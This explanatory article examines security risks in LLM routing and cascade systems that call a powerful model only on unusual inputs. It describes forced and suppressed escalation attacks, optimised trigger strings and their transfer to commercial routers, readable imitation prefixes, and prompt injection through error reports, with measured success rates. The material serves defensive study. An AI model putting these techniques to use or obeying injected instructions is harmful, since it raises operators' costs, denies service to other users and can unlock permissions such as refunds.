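# Security risks of calling a powerful model only on unusual inputs

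## What does it mean to call a powerful model only on unusual inputs?

In a common design for AI systems, a cheap model or a simple program handles ordinary inputs, and the system calls a more powerful model only when something fails, looks odd or seems hard. Passing an input to the powerful model is called escalation. Most of these models are large language models (LLMs), which generate text in response to text. The design saves money but creates a security problem, because an input's contents affect whether it reaches the powerful model, and outsiders write many of the inputs.

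For example, an online shop's support desk might receive 10,000 messages a day. A cheap model answers questions about deliveries and returns. If its answer looks doubtful or an order database lookup fails, the system calls a powerful model and sends it the customer's message, the cheap model's attempt and any error report. Unlike the cheap model, the powerful model can also issue refunds.

### What triggers the call

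The shop could choose a model before either one has written anything. A router does this by computing a score from the incoming message and using it to pick a model. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) describes this as a single decision that maps each query to one model. The score usually estimates difficulty. It may come from a rule of thumb, such as text length or word rarity, or from a classifier trained on records of which model did well on which question. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) points out that length is a poor guide. A four-word question about whether a contract is valid may need legal expertise, while a request to pull every email address out of a long document is easy. The paper adds that operators often override the score for medical, legal, financial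 and security questions and send those straight to the stronger model. A customer may be able to trigger this override just by bringing up the topic.

Alternatively, in a cascade, the cheap model answers first and the system calls the powerful model only if that answer looks unreliable. This requires some measure of confidence, and *When Efficiency Backfires* (Sun, Chen and Li, 2026) lists several. The most common is a second small language model that judges the answer. Other cascades ask the cheap model to state its own confidence, ask it the question several times and check whether the answers agree, or measure how strongly it prefers its first token (a word or piece of a word) over the alternatives.

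Low confidence is an imperfect reason to escalate, because the powerful model may do no better. The deferral rule decides whether to keep the cheap model's answer or pass the input to the powerful model. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) uses the term for two-model cascades in general. The simplest deferral rule compares confidence with a cutoff. A trained rule learns from questions that both models have answered to predict whether the powerful model would correct a mistake by the cheap one. *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing* (2026) describes earlier work of this kind. Elbakoury and colleagues give an example in which a cutoff escalates the wrong requests. Suppose escalation raises expected quality from 0.79 to 0.80 on one type of request and from 0.81 to 1.00 on another, and the budget covers only one of them. A rule that escalates whatever falls below 0.80 would choose the first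 type and gain 0.01 instead of 0.19.

The trigger can also come from outside both models. The system may call the powerful model when a tool returns an error, a program crashes, or a monitor flags an unusual pattern of activity. LiteLLM, which makes software for directing requests among models, surveyed how routing products handle a prompt too long for the chosen model. It found that they typically send the request anyway, catch the error and retry on a bigger model. This method doesn't require judging the request's difficulty, because the error triggers the switch.

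Real systems combine these triggers. In Moslem and Kelleher's example, a classifier first chooses a model, and the system can still escalate the input afterwards if confidence falls below a threshold. The shop would probably use a similar combination, plus the database alarm.

### The threshold

Underneath, the rule is nearly always the same. The system computes a score s(x) for an input x and compares it with a threshold τ:

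escalate x if s(x) ≥ τ; otherwise keep x with the cheap model.

Some systems instead score the cheap model's chance of success, which reverses the inequality. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), for instance, sends an input to the larger model when the smaller model's predicted success falls below τ. A yes-or-no failure alarm also fits the rule, with a score of 1 when it fires and 0 when it does not, but the operator then cannot adjust how many inputs go to the larger model by changing τ.

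Where the threshold τ is adjustable, the operator usually sets it by looking at normal traffic. The share of inputs that goes to the powerful model is the escalation rate. Suppose the shop wants a rate of 5%. It scores a sample of 10,000 past messages, sorts them by score, and sets τ to the lowest of the top 500 scores. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) describes operators of deployed routers calibrating the threshold on an expected workload to limit the fraction of queries that reach the strong model.

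The 5% is the rate on the sample. The rule does not fix the rate on later traffic, which changes if the messages change. A difference between the inputs used for training or testing and the inputs in use is called a distribution shift, and it can happen without an attacker. For each set of test questions, *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) set the threshold at the median score, so that half the questions would go to the strong model. One router's median score was about 0.245 on multiple-choice exam questions and about 0.160 on open-ended ones. An operator who tuned that router on the exam questions and then received the open-ended ones would escalate fewer than half of them.

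Some methods set τ more carefully. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) discusses cascades that start from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a held-out sample to choose a cutoff with a bounded error rate. It also notes that routing and deferral policies do not by themselves check how many wrong answers each stage accepts. Standard conformal guarantees assume that new inputs come from the same source as the sample, and an attacker has good reason to break that assumption.

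### Why operators build it

Mostly they build it for the money. Elbakoury and colleagues work with a hypothetical price list, typical of September 2026, on which the powerful model costs about 25 times as much per query as the cheap one. If k is that price ratio and r the escalation rate, a router cuts the bill, compared with using the powerful model for everything, by a factor of

k / (rk + 1 − r).

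At k = 25 and r = 5% the factor is 11.4, and at r = 2% it is 16.9. At the same prices, the shop would pay $150 a day to send every message to the powerful model. With a cascade and a 5% rate, it would pay about $13.50 a day, including the cheap model's first attempt at every message.

This saving can shrink or disappear, though. The formula assumes that all queries are equally long, but hard ones are often longer. Elbakoury and colleagues calculate that if the escalated 2% use 100 times as many tokens as the rest, the factor drops from 16.9 to about 1.46. A two-model cascade also costs more than calling the powerful model directly if the share of the cheap model's answers that pass the check is below the ratio of the cheap model's price to the powerful model's, here 4%.

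Calling a powerful model only on unusual inputs also makes most responses faster, because small models respond more quickly, although the customer waits for two models whenever a cascade escalates. Operators may also want to keep a less predictable model out of routine work. They can test a fixed program or a narrow model fairly thoroughly on ordinary cases, but a powerful model with tools can behave unexpectedly in more ways. InfoQ's *Foundry Model Router Expands from Two Regions to 28* (2026) cites the cloud engineer Christos Panagiotidis, who warns that a new model in a router's pool may change the style of answers, tool use, refusals and patterns of failure even while the output format stays the same. Sending such a model only one message in twenty limits how much traffic those changes affect, but ordinary testing is least informative for the messages it does receive.

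The design is in wide commercial use. Microsoft's router is a trained language model that, by default, picks the most cost-effective of the models that come within a small margin of the best one for a given prompt, for example 1% to 2%. In August 2026 InfoQ reported that the product had expanded from two cloud regions to 28, and noted that the announcement contained no accuracy or cost figures. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare launched a router on 30 September, which its *Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router* (2026) presents as a way to balance expected quality against token costs. According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026), the router's classifier scores complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context. In Cloudflare's own benchmark, the system's success rate was ten points lower than that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at a third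 of the cost. The coding platform Replit also picks a model for each task. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes a variant in which the cheap model decides when to consult the stronger one. Some safety filters pass only suspicious conversations to a heavier classifier.

### What an attacker wants

An attacker can try to make the system call the powerful model when it otherwise would not (forced escalation), prevent the system from calling it when it should (suppressed escalation), or control what the powerful model does once called. An attack can combine these aims. For example, someone who wants an undeserved refund from the shop has to get the cheap model to escalate the request, then persuade the powerful model to issue the refund.

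The simplest reason to force escalation is to get a better answer at the cheap price, which Shafran and colleagues call arbitrage. Suppose an application charges X per query, which is viable only because a router sends most queries to the cheap model, and direct access to the powerful model costs Y. A user who forces escalation saves Y − X per query, and the operator covers the difference.

Other attackers want to raise the operator's costs. Suppose someone sends the shop 1,000 extra messages a day and all of them escalate. Traffic rises by a tenth, but the daily bill more than doubles, from $13.50 to about $29. The sums are small for one shop, but the ratio is the same at any scale, and longer messages increase it.

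Forced escalation can also harm other users. Sun and colleagues compare repeated triggering of expensive models to a denial-of-service attack, which uses up shared resources and degrades the service for everyone else. The US standards agency NIST (2025) uses the term "availability attack" for this kind of disruption to other people's timely and reliable access. A spending cap does not remove the problem. If the shop stops escalating after 1,000 cases a day and an attacker uses up that allowance by mid-morning, every customer with a hard case gets only the cheap model until midnight.

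The shop's most important reason for limiting calls to its powerful model is authority, because that model can issue refunds. In other systems, the model that handles failures may be able to edit code, restart servers or read private records. Research on routers and cascades has paid more attention to cost and answer quality, which are most of what an attacker can target when the models only write text. When the powerful model has permissions that the cheap one lacks, an attacker who triggers escalation is also a step closer to using those permissions.

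An attacker can also benefit from preventing a call to the powerful model. Zhang and colleagues distinguish quality hijacking, in which an intermediary tampers with someone else's query so that a weaker model answers it badly, from safety bypass, in which a malicious user steers a harmful request towards a model less likely to refuse. At the shop, a fraudster might want a claim to look so ordinary that the powerful model never examines it.

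### What an attacker knows and can touch

In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the target's internals. NIST defines this as full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture, and notes that researchers study such strong attackers mainly to test the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no such access and may only be able to send inputs and observe results. Intermediate cases are called grey-box. Zhang and colleagues use the term for an attacker who can see the router's scores but not how it works.

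Papers use "black-box" to describe different situations. For Sun and colleagues, the attacker can query the system and observe its answers, response times and cost signals. A slow reply may be a sign that the powerful model wrote it. Microsoft's router includes the selected model's name in every response, which helps the operator audit decisions but would help an attacker just as much if the application passed that field along. For Shafran and colleagues, the black-box attacker sends no test queries to the target. The attacker prepares the attack on a surrogate, a different router whose parameters are known, and relies on it working against the target too. This transferred attack leaves the operator with no series of failed attempts to notice.

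The usual tool for moving a score is an adversarial trigger: text or pixels, found by optimisation, that an attacker adds to an input to change the system's decision. For a router, Zhang and colleagues write the attacker's goal as a search for a string t that maximises

the average, over queries q, of P(target model | t + q),

where P is the router's estimate in favour of the model the attacker wants and t + q is the query with the string placed in front. Because the average runs over many queries, a successful trigger is reusable and works on questions the attacker has not seen. Shafran and colleagues search for one by starting from an arbitrary string and replacing one token at a time, keeping the replacements that raise the score. The result need not mean anything to a human reader.

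Prompt injection relies instead on the meaning of the text. The attacker hides instructions in data that a model reads, hoping the model will follow them instead of its operator's. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) defines the indirect form, in which the instructions sit in content that an AI agent retrieves, such as a document, a web page, a tool's output or a support ticket. The two techniques suit different parts of the system. A router's score is a number, and Shafran and colleagues had little success in raising it with plain instructions, whereas the shop's powerful model reads the customer's message and the error report to decide what to do. If the failed database lookup copied the customer's text into its error message, the powerful model reads the attacker's words twice, the second time in what looks like the shop's own report.

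## Which inputs does the powerful model end up seeing?

The shop's powerful model receives mostly messages that caused trouble for the cheap model or the order database, rather than a typical day's messages. It also receives any that someone wrote to cause that trouble. If the shop rarely calls the model, even a few of these deliberately written messages can make up much of its input.

### How selection concentrates hostile messages

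Let p be the hostile share of incoming messages, and suppose for now that every hostile message escalates. Benign messages escalate at rate r. Out of N messages, pN are hostile and all of them reach the powerful model. The other (1 − p)N are benign, and (1 − p)rN of those reach it too. Dividing the hostile arrivals by all arrivals cancels N:

hostile share of escalated messages = p / (p + (1 − p)r).

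Suppose that 10 of the shop's 10,000 daily messages are hostile, so that p = 0.1%.

| Benign escalation rate r | Benign messages escalated per day | Hostile messages escalated per day | Hostile share of escalated messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 500 | 10 | 2% |
| 1% | about 100 | 10 | 9% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | 10 | 50% |

When fewer benign messages are sent to the powerful model, an attacker can supply a larger share of its inputs. If the shop improves its cheap model until only one benign message in a thousand needs the powerful model, then even with no change in the attacker's behavior, half of the messages the powerful model receives are hostile.

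Every row has 10 hostile messages, the same number the powerful model would see if the shop sent it everything. Selection only removes benign messages. This matters wherever the shop relies on an average over all traffic. A test set of 500 messages drawn at random from all traffic would probably contain no hostile messages, but in the last row half the messages the model handles are hostile. If the shop later trained the model on those messages, an attacker would have written half of the training examples.

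Triggers do not always work. If a hostile message escalates with probability a, the share becomes

pa / (pa + (1 − p)r).

If 1% of benign messages escalate (r = 1%) and the trigger works half the time (a = 0.5), 5 hostile messages arrive alongside about 100 benign ones, and the hostile share is 4.8% instead of 9.1%. An attacker can make up the difference by sending 20 messages instead of 10. The ratio of hostile to benign messages among those escalated is the ratio in all traffic multiplied by a/r. With a perfect trigger and r = 1%, that multiplier is 100. If hostile messages escalate as often as benign ones, the multiplier is 1 and selection doesn't change the hostile share. An attacker who suppresses escalation pushes it below 1, so hostile messages make up a smaller share of what the powerful model receives than of what the shop receives.

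These figures are for a fixed threshold. The shop might instead keep its overall escalation rate fixed by resetting the threshold based on each day's traffic. Hostile messages that score highly then displace benign ones. At an overall rate of 1%, the shop escalates 100 messages a day, 10 of them hostile, so ten customers with hard cases lose the help they would otherwise have had. At a rate of 0.1%, the shop escalates only 10 messages a day, all of them hostile.

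To apply the formula to a real service, an operator needs values for p and a. Attack experiments such as those of Shafran and colleagues give success rates for particular triggers on particular routers. They don't provide p, because the researchers chose how many hostile queries to send. The cascade experiments below don't provide it either, because they used benchmark questions and included no attacker. The 0.1% used here for p is an assumption, and an operator would have to estimate the real figure from its own traffic.

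### Harder inputs without an attacker

Selection changes the mix of inputs the powerful model receives even if everyone is honest. Sun and colleagues point out that the output of each stage in a cascade determines the input distribution of the next. The formula above also works with "hard" in place of "hostile". In an example from Elbakoury and colleagues, a router receives 80 easy requests and 20 hard ones. It keeps 70 easy and 10 hard requests with the cheap model and sends the other 10 of each to the powerful one. The router sorts 80% of the requests correctly, and the share of hard requests rises from 20% of all traffic to 50% of what the powerful model receives.

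An accuracy figure measured on all traffic can therefore be far too high for the inputs that escalate. Suppose the powerful model would get 95% of all inputs right, but only 70% of the tenth that escalates. Its accuracy x on the other nine tenths follows from

0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × x = 95%,

which gives x = 97.8%. The escalated tenth contains 60% of the errors the model would make if it answered everything. In service, the cheap model answers the inputs that the powerful model would have found easy, so the operator who bought a 95% accurate model gets one that is wrong on three inputs in ten.

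Elbakoury and colleagues predict a cascade's overall accuracy by adding two products: the share of inputs kept times the cheap model's accuracy on those, and the share escalated times the powerful model's accuracy on those. It is easy to mistakenly use the powerful model's overall accuracy in the second product. In their illustration, half the inputs are easy and half are hard. The cheap model answers every easy input correctly, and a perfect check keeps exactly those. The powerful model would also get every easy input right, but only 20% of the hard ones, for an overall accuracy of 60%. The mistaken calculation gives an accuracy of 80% for the cascade. The correct figure is 60%, because the powerful model receives only the hard half.

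They also measured the effect in a real cascade, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna as the cheap model and GPT-6.1 Sol as the powerful one, on 1,319 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark. A second call to Luna rated its confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, and the system escalated the problem to Sol if the rating was too low. Sol was right on 97.88% of all the problems but on only 94.12% of the escalated ones. The reported figures imply that about 340 problems, roughly 26%, were escalated, and that Sol got 20 of them wrong, which is some 70% of its errors. It made about 8 mistakes on the remaining 979 or so, an accuracy of 99.2%.

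The gap is smaller than in the 95% example, probably because these problems are easy for both models. It was still large enough to make a forecast based on Sol's overall accuracy too high. The forecast for the cascade was 98.92%, and the actual score was 97.95%. The cascade was still about as accurate as Sol alone and cost less than half as much. These results come from one benchmark and one pair of models, with a single answer from each model per question.

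Similar calculations are hard to make for other published systems because they require a confusion matrix, a table of how many easy and hard inputs went to each model. Elbakoury and colleagues found that none of the routing systems they reviewed reported one on a comparable scale.

### When both models fail on the same inputs

The powerful model is less accurate on inputs the cheap model gets wrong because the two models tend to fail on the same inputs. If their errors were independent, the powerful model would be as accurate on the cheap model's failures as on any other inputs.

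A small share of inputs that both models get wrong can make the powerful model much less accurate on the inputs it receives. Suppose both models always fail on 2.8% of inputs, and on the rest the cheap model fails 7.4% of the time and the powerful model 2.2%, independently. Overall, the cheap model is then wrong on about 10% of inputs, the powerful model on about 5%, and both on about 3%. If the deferral rule escalates exactly the cheap model's mistakes, the powerful model fails on about three of every ten inputs it receives. This matches the example of a model that is 95% accurate overall but 70% accurate on the escalated tenth.

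In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) uses the same kind of mixture to explain joint failures and measures how often every model in a pool gets a question wrong. If all the models fail on a share β of questions, a router or cascade that returns one of their answers can be at most 1 − β accurate. β was 5.2% for 67 models on a set of competition mathematics problems, and 7.9% for 18 models on hard programming problems. A cascade usually has only two models, and any two models from a pool must fail together at least as often as the whole pool does.

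How often every model failed on the same question depended heavily on the question's format. Chen found no question that every model missed among 130 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science. When 79 of these questions were asked without the options, 12.7% of them were missed by every model. When dozens of models choose among a few options, at least one is likely to guess correctly. Multiple-choice tests may therefore understate how often models fail together on open-ended requests, such as those a support desk receives. The number of questions that every model missed is small, though: 17 in mathematics, 5 in programming and 10 in science.

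Shared difficulty also affects which inputs a deferral rule picks. A confidence score can be good at spotting the cheap model's mistakes simply because it recognises questions that are hard for everyone. *Is Escalation Worth It?* derives what this costs. For a two-model cascade, the accuracy gain over escalating the same number of inputs at random, averaged over all escalation rates, is

Γ(cheap) − Γ(powerful), where Γ = π(1 − π)(A − ½).

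A is the probability that the cheap model's confidence score is higher on a question that model gets right than on one it gets wrong, so a useless score has A = ½. Suppose the cheap model has accuracy π = 80%, the powerful model has π = 95%, and the score has A = 0.9 for the cheap model. If the score doesn't predict the powerful model's mistakes at all, the average gain is 6.4 percentage points. If it predicts them as well as it predicts the cheap model's, the gain falls to 4.5 points, because the powerful model also gets more of the escalated questions wrong.

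The paper tested this with simulated scores, keeping A at 0.9 for the first model while making the score depend increasingly on shared difficulty. In cascades of up to three models, the first stage's gain over random escalation fell from 4.5 points to 1.4 on a broad multiple-choice exam, and from 3.9 to −1.1 on a mathematics benchmark, where random escalation would have done better. Real scores were less extreme, and shared errors usually reduced the value of escalating without eliminating it. Across five benchmarks and nine kinds of score, two-model cascades were on average 2.1 to 8.2 points more accurate than the best single model at the same budget.

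*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports the most severe measured drop. The researchers replayed recorded verdicts as cascades in which a cheap classifier marks a text against a list of criteria and an LLM takes over the doubtful cases. On one set of learner essays, the LLM was right on 52.8% of the marks that the classifier got right and only 9.4% of those it got wrong. This result is a poor guide to ordinary cascades because the classifier was more accurate than the LLM on these essays, and almost half of the "correct" marks depended on how the researchers rounded an average of human ratings.

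In a broader test from the same study, Rao and Callison-Burch took the most confident errors of another cheap judge on seven sets of texts. A cascade would keep these errors and never send the inputs to the powerful model. Escalating those inputs would rarely have corrected the errors, because the LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if errors were independent.

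Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same option about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. This agreement was higher among more accurate models, even those from different companies. Buying the powerful model from another supplier may therefore add less independence than it appears to.

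This measure is how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, so it can be high even when they are rarely wrong together. On a legal benchmark in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Yet at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. The difficulty was knowing which model to believe, and a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

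### Thresholds on unfamiliar traffic

The escalation rate can change greatly when the traffic changes, even without an attack. Before running their attacks, Shafran and colleagues set thresholds for four routers, aiming to send half of all queries to the strong model. They based the thresholds on 55,000 queries from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with language models and compare the answers. With the same thresholds, the routers sent about 98% of queries to the strong model on two other benchmarks, one of multiple-choice exam questions and one of school mathematics.

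To fix this, the researchers set new thresholds using 1,000 questions from each of the two benchmarks. The routers then sent between 43% and 56% of the test questions to the strong model. For a third benchmark, made up of open-ended questions, the researchers kept the chat-based thresholds because the two kinds of text were similar. The routers still sent between 57% and 81% of those questions to the strong model, instead of half.

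At the shop, an escalation rate of 98% would eliminate nearly all of the saving. Hostile messages would also no longer be concentrated in the powerful model's input, because it would receive almost every message. A threshold can instead escalate too few messages. If a change in what customers ask about cut the shop's escalation rate for benign messages from 5% to 1%, the hostile share of escalated messages would rise from 2% to 9%, but the bill would fall, so an operator who monitored only costs might mistake the change for an improvement.

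Some operators cause the change in traffic themselves by putting a cache in front of the router. The cache stores earlier answers and reuses them when a similar question arrives, so it removes the common questions and leaves the router with the unusual ones. Elbakoury and colleagues built a sequence of queries in which the repeated ones were easy and the new ones were hard. An estimate that assumed the cache would remove a representative sample of these queries underestimated the remaining model costs by 34%.

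Changing the model can also make a threshold obsolete. *When Should LLMs Reason?* (2026) uses a measure of a model's uncertainty to decide when it should work through a problem at length instead of answering directly. The best cutoff was 32 for three small models, 39 for a larger one, and between 10 and 30 for models that tend to write long answers. The paper warns that these values may not transfer to a new model and proposes re-estimating them from a small sample.

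Other evidence on unfamiliar inputs is more limited. *Beyond Static RAG* (2026) tested a system that uses fixed thresholds to choose how to handle a long document. It made the best available choice 99% of the time on the documents used to set the thresholds and 88.5% of the time on 50 documents from elsewhere. This is a much milder failure than the one Shafran and colleagues saw, though both sets of documents were English academic texts.

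In *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026), no router beat the best single model on unfamiliar queries when the comparison ignored cost. Unfamiliarity may not be the main reason, because Chen found that a trained router barely beat the best single model even on questions similar to the training data (90.6% versus 90.1%). Such routers could still save money, but they are poor at finding the cases where a usually weaker model happens to be right.

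A fresh sample of normal traffic corrects the benign rate, but it contains too few hostile messages to show how they score. The shop's sample of 10,000 would contain about ten. The threshold could be exactly right for customers even if every attacker who tried could cross it.

### Suspicious inputs in one place

The concentration of attacks in escalated messages exposes the powerful model, but it can also help staff find the attacks. At r = 1%, the shop escalates about 110 messages a day, of which 10 are hostile. One member of staff could read them all, and about one in eleven would be an attack, compared with one in a thousand if they read messages at random from the whole day's traffic.

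The shop could also look for customers whose messages go to the strong model abnormally often, as Shafran and colleagues suggest. If each of an ordinary customer's messages has a 5% chance of escalating, independently of the others, five or more out of 20 would escalate only about 0.3% of the time. All 20 messages from an attacker with a reliable trigger would escalate.

Some honest customers do not fit that calculation. Someone with a complicated dispute may send several hard messages in a row. Elbakoury and colleagues note that difficulty estimators trained mostly on a majority language are more likely to be wrong about queries in other languages, so a whole group of customers could look suspicious. An attacker can also spread messages over many accounts so that no single account stands out.

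Once messages have escalated, it is also hard to tell the hostile ones from the merely unusual. The benign messages that escalate include garbled text, strange requests and questions that neither model can answer, so a detector that flags anything unusual would flag many of them. If the trigger works half the time, five of the ten hostile messages stay with the cheap model. Attacks designed to suppress escalation stay there too, and staff would find them only if they also read a random sample of the messages that never escalated.

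## Can an attacker fool a router that reads the query first?

An attacker can often fool a router that reads the query first. The router scores the text of a query to pick a model, and whoever writes the query can add text that raises the score. In the main experiments, attackers who could compute the router's scores redirected to the powerful model 73% to 100% of the queries that would have stayed with the cheap one. Attacks on hidden routers were less reliable, and results varied widely between commercial services.

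### How a learned router scores a query

Shafran and colleagues attacked four routers from RouteLLM, an open-source collection released in 2024. Each router uses a different method to estimate the probability that the powerful model would answer a query better than the cheap one, and escalates the query if that probability reaches the threshold.

The similarity-ranking router keeps a record of past queries and of which model's answer people preferred. It turns a new query into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and gives the most weight to past queries with similar embeddings. From those weighted votes it works out a strength s for the powerful model and c for the cheap one. The score is

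P = 1 / (1 + e^(c − s)),

which is ½ when the two strengths are equal and approaches 1 as the powerful model's lead grows. This router has no trained parameters. It calculates the strengths afresh for every query.

The matrix-factorisation router uses the same formula but learns the strengths in advance. Training produces a function that takes a query's embedding and a representation of a model, and returns a score for how well the model should do on the query.

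The third router is a classifier built on BERT, a small language model used for analysing text. It outputs probabilities for three outcomes: the powerful model wins, the two tie, or the cheap model wins. The score is the probability that the powerful model wins.

The last router is an LLM, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model fine-tuned to predict a grade from 1 to 5 for the cheap model's answer. Its score is the probability that the grade will be below 4.

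None of the four routers answers the query itself. They have learned what hard queries tend to look like, so an easy query that looks hard can get a high score.

### Searching for a trigger

The attack puts a short string of tokens in front of the query. To find the string, Shafran and colleagues started with one token repeated several times. At each step, their program picked a position at random, tried 32 random replacements there and kept whichever version scored highest. It stopped after 100 steps, or earlier if 25 steps in a row brought no improvement. The average search took 58 steps and scored roughly 1,900 strings. Even against the slowest router, a search took about half an hour on one graphics processor.

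The program scored the string without a query, so a single search produces a trigger that the attacker can reuse on any query. For some routers, adding a query after the trigger often lowered the score. But the trigger's own score was so high that the combination usually still scored well above the query alone.

Shafran and colleagues made ten triggers for each router and tested them on 72 open-ended questions, 100 multiple-choice exam questions and 100 school mathematics problems. They set the thresholds so that about half of normal queries would go to the powerful model. Their main measure was the upgrade rate, the share of queries normally kept with the cheap model that went to the powerful one once the trigger was added. In the white-box tests, the upgrade rate was 100% for the BERT classifier on all three sets, between 90% and 100% for the similarity router, and between 78% and 100%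 for matrix factorisation. The LLM scorer had the lowest rate, 73% on the open-ended questions, but reached 94% and 95% on the other two sets. No trigger moved a query from the powerful model to the cheap one, so an attacker could add a trigger to every query without first working out which ones needed it.

The search uses only the router's scores, not its internals, so Zhang and colleagues class it as a grey-box attack. They repeated it on the same four routers, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the powerful model, and upgraded between 86% and 99% of the mathematics problems. A service that showed users its routing score would give an attacker everything this search needs.

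An attacker who wants better answers also needs the powerful model to answer properly despite the trigger, and it usually did. Some replies mentioned a jumble of characters before answering the question, but refusals were rare. When Shafran and colleagues used GPT-4 as the powerful model, accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 62–68% without the trigger to 85–90% with it. Scores hardly changed on the open-ended questions, where the cheap model was already nearly as good. The attacker gains most where the powerful model is much better than the cheap one, which is also where an operator has the most reason to limit its use.

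Plain instructions that call a query complex worked poorly, probably because these routers learned to produce a score and not to follow instructions.

### Routers the attacker cannot inspect

Most attackers cannot run the target router themselves, but they can search for a trigger on a surrogate router and hope it also works on the target. Shafran and colleagues tested every pairing of their four routers. The table shows the upgrade rates on the exam questions, in percent. Where the surrogate and the target are the same router, the figure is the white-box rate.

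| Trigger found on | Target: similarity ranking | Target: matrix factorisation | Target: BERT classifier | Target: LLM scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity ranking | 90 | 66 | 44 | 81 |
| Matrix factorisation | 82 | 78 | 56 | 74 |
| BERT classifier | 64 | 16 | 100 | 80 |
| LLM scorer | 53 | 20 | 46 | 95 |

The choice of surrogate makes a large difference. Triggers found on the similarity router upgraded 66% of queries at the matrix-factorisation router, while triggers found on the BERT classifier upgraded only 16%. The similarity and matrix-factorisation routers both compare embeddings, which may be why triggers transfer so well between them. Making a separate trigger for each query did not improve the weak pairings, and the BERT-based attack on matrix factorisation upgraded 13% of queries this way.

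These conditions favour transfer, though. All four routers come from the same developers and learned from much the same data, and the method assumes a surrogate trained on data similar to the target's. A router trained on a company's own customer queries might be harder to attack this way. The tests on commercial services are better evidence on this point, because the researchers did not know how those routers worked.

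### Commercial routers in late 2024

Shafran and colleagues took the 40 triggers they had already made and tried them on commercial routing services, using the 72 open-ended questions.

Unify let customers set weights for quality and cost. The researchers chose weights that sent 49% of normal queries to GPT-4o and the rest to Mixtral 8x7B, a cheaper open model. The triggers then moved 79% to 91% of Mixtral's queries to GPT-4o, depending on which surrogate the triggers came from. The 72 queries cost $0.13 without triggers and $0.21 to $0.23 with them, about 1.7 times as much.

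The triggers were much less effective against NotDiamond. It already sent 82% of the normal queries to GPT-4o, and the triggers upgraded only 15% to 21% of the rest, typically two or three of about 13 questions. They also downgraded 1% to 3% of queries, which offset part of the gain. The small number of queries left to upgrade doesn't fully explain this resistance. When OpenAI's o1-mini replaced GPT-4o as the powerful model, NotDiamond sent about half of the normal queries to each model, and the upgrade rate was still only 13% to 16%.

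OpenRouter normally sent 96% of the queries to Llama 3 70B and 4% to GPT-4o. Nine of the 40 triggers made it send every query to GPT-4o, and the others had no effect. When a trigger worked, the cost rose more than eightfold, from $0.03 to $0.25. The researchers could not explain this all-or-nothing pattern, because OpenRouter had not documented how the router worked. An attacker needs only one working trigger. Someone who tried these 40 in random order would find one after about four attempts on average, and could then use it on every query.

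They also tried a fourth service, Martian, but excluded it because it appeared to use the same model every time, regardless of the list of models they gave it.

Unify and OpenRouter differ in cost largely because of how much traffic was already going to the expensive model. A trigger that always works removes the saving from routing on the attacker's queries, so operators who save the most by routing lose the most on each attacked query. At the support desk's prices, routing normally cuts the average cost per query by a factor of about 1.9 if the router escalates half its queries, and 11.4 if it escalates 5%.

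### Imitating a hard question

The triggers described so far are strings of unrelated tokens, odd enough for a simple filter to detect unless the attacker also optimises them to look natural. In *Life-Cycle Routing Vulnerabilities of LLM Router*, Lin, Ji and colleagues (2025) used readable text instead. They ran a large collection of questions through several routers on their own machines and selected those routed to the powerful model with the highest confidence. These questions tended to be long and to contain formal task descriptions. The researchers then used GPT-4o to extract the common features and turn them into generic openings that could go in front of any question without changing what it asked.

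With these openings, the LLM scorer sent 68.75% of simple questions to the powerful model, the matrix-factorisation router sent 37.44% and the similarity router sent 30.21%. A white-box attack on the LLM scorer, which used its internal gradients to choose tokens, reached 76.5%. Lin and colleagues counted every simple question that went to the powerful model once the trigger was added, including any that would have gone there without it, so these figures are not directly comparable with upgrade rates, and the trigger's own effect may be smaller.

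Lin and colleagues copied the form of the hard queries in the router's data, which may explain why their method worked when telling the router that a query was complex did not. A sentence that claims a query is hard doesn't necessarily resemble those hard queries. Zhang and colleagues found some evidence for this explanation inside the LLM scorer. They took more than 1,100 simple queries and a similar number of complex ones, added triggers, and looked at the router's internal representation of each text. The simple queries with triggers formed a tight cluster, well away from ordinary simple queries and closer to the complex ones.

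An even cruder attack may work on some routers. In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem et al. (2026) tested three routers trained on human preferences and two commercial ones, and found that they often routed queries by category. A BERT-based router sent every coding and mathematics query to the most powerful model, including those a simpler model could have handled. To fool a router like that, an attacker might only need to present an ordinary question as a programming exercise.

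### Does the type of router matter?

Lin and colleagues concluded that routers built on deep neural networks, such as the LLM scorer, are the weakest and that training-free ones, such as similarity ranking, are the most robust. The evidence is mixed for attacks on a finished router. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the readable-text attack on mathematics problems, it upgraded 90.4% of queries at the BERT classifier, 79.4% at the similarity router, 62.8% at the matrix-factorisation router and 41.0% at the LLM scorer. Both studies tested all of these routers except the BERT classifier, and the other three ranked in the reverse of the order that Lin and colleagues found.

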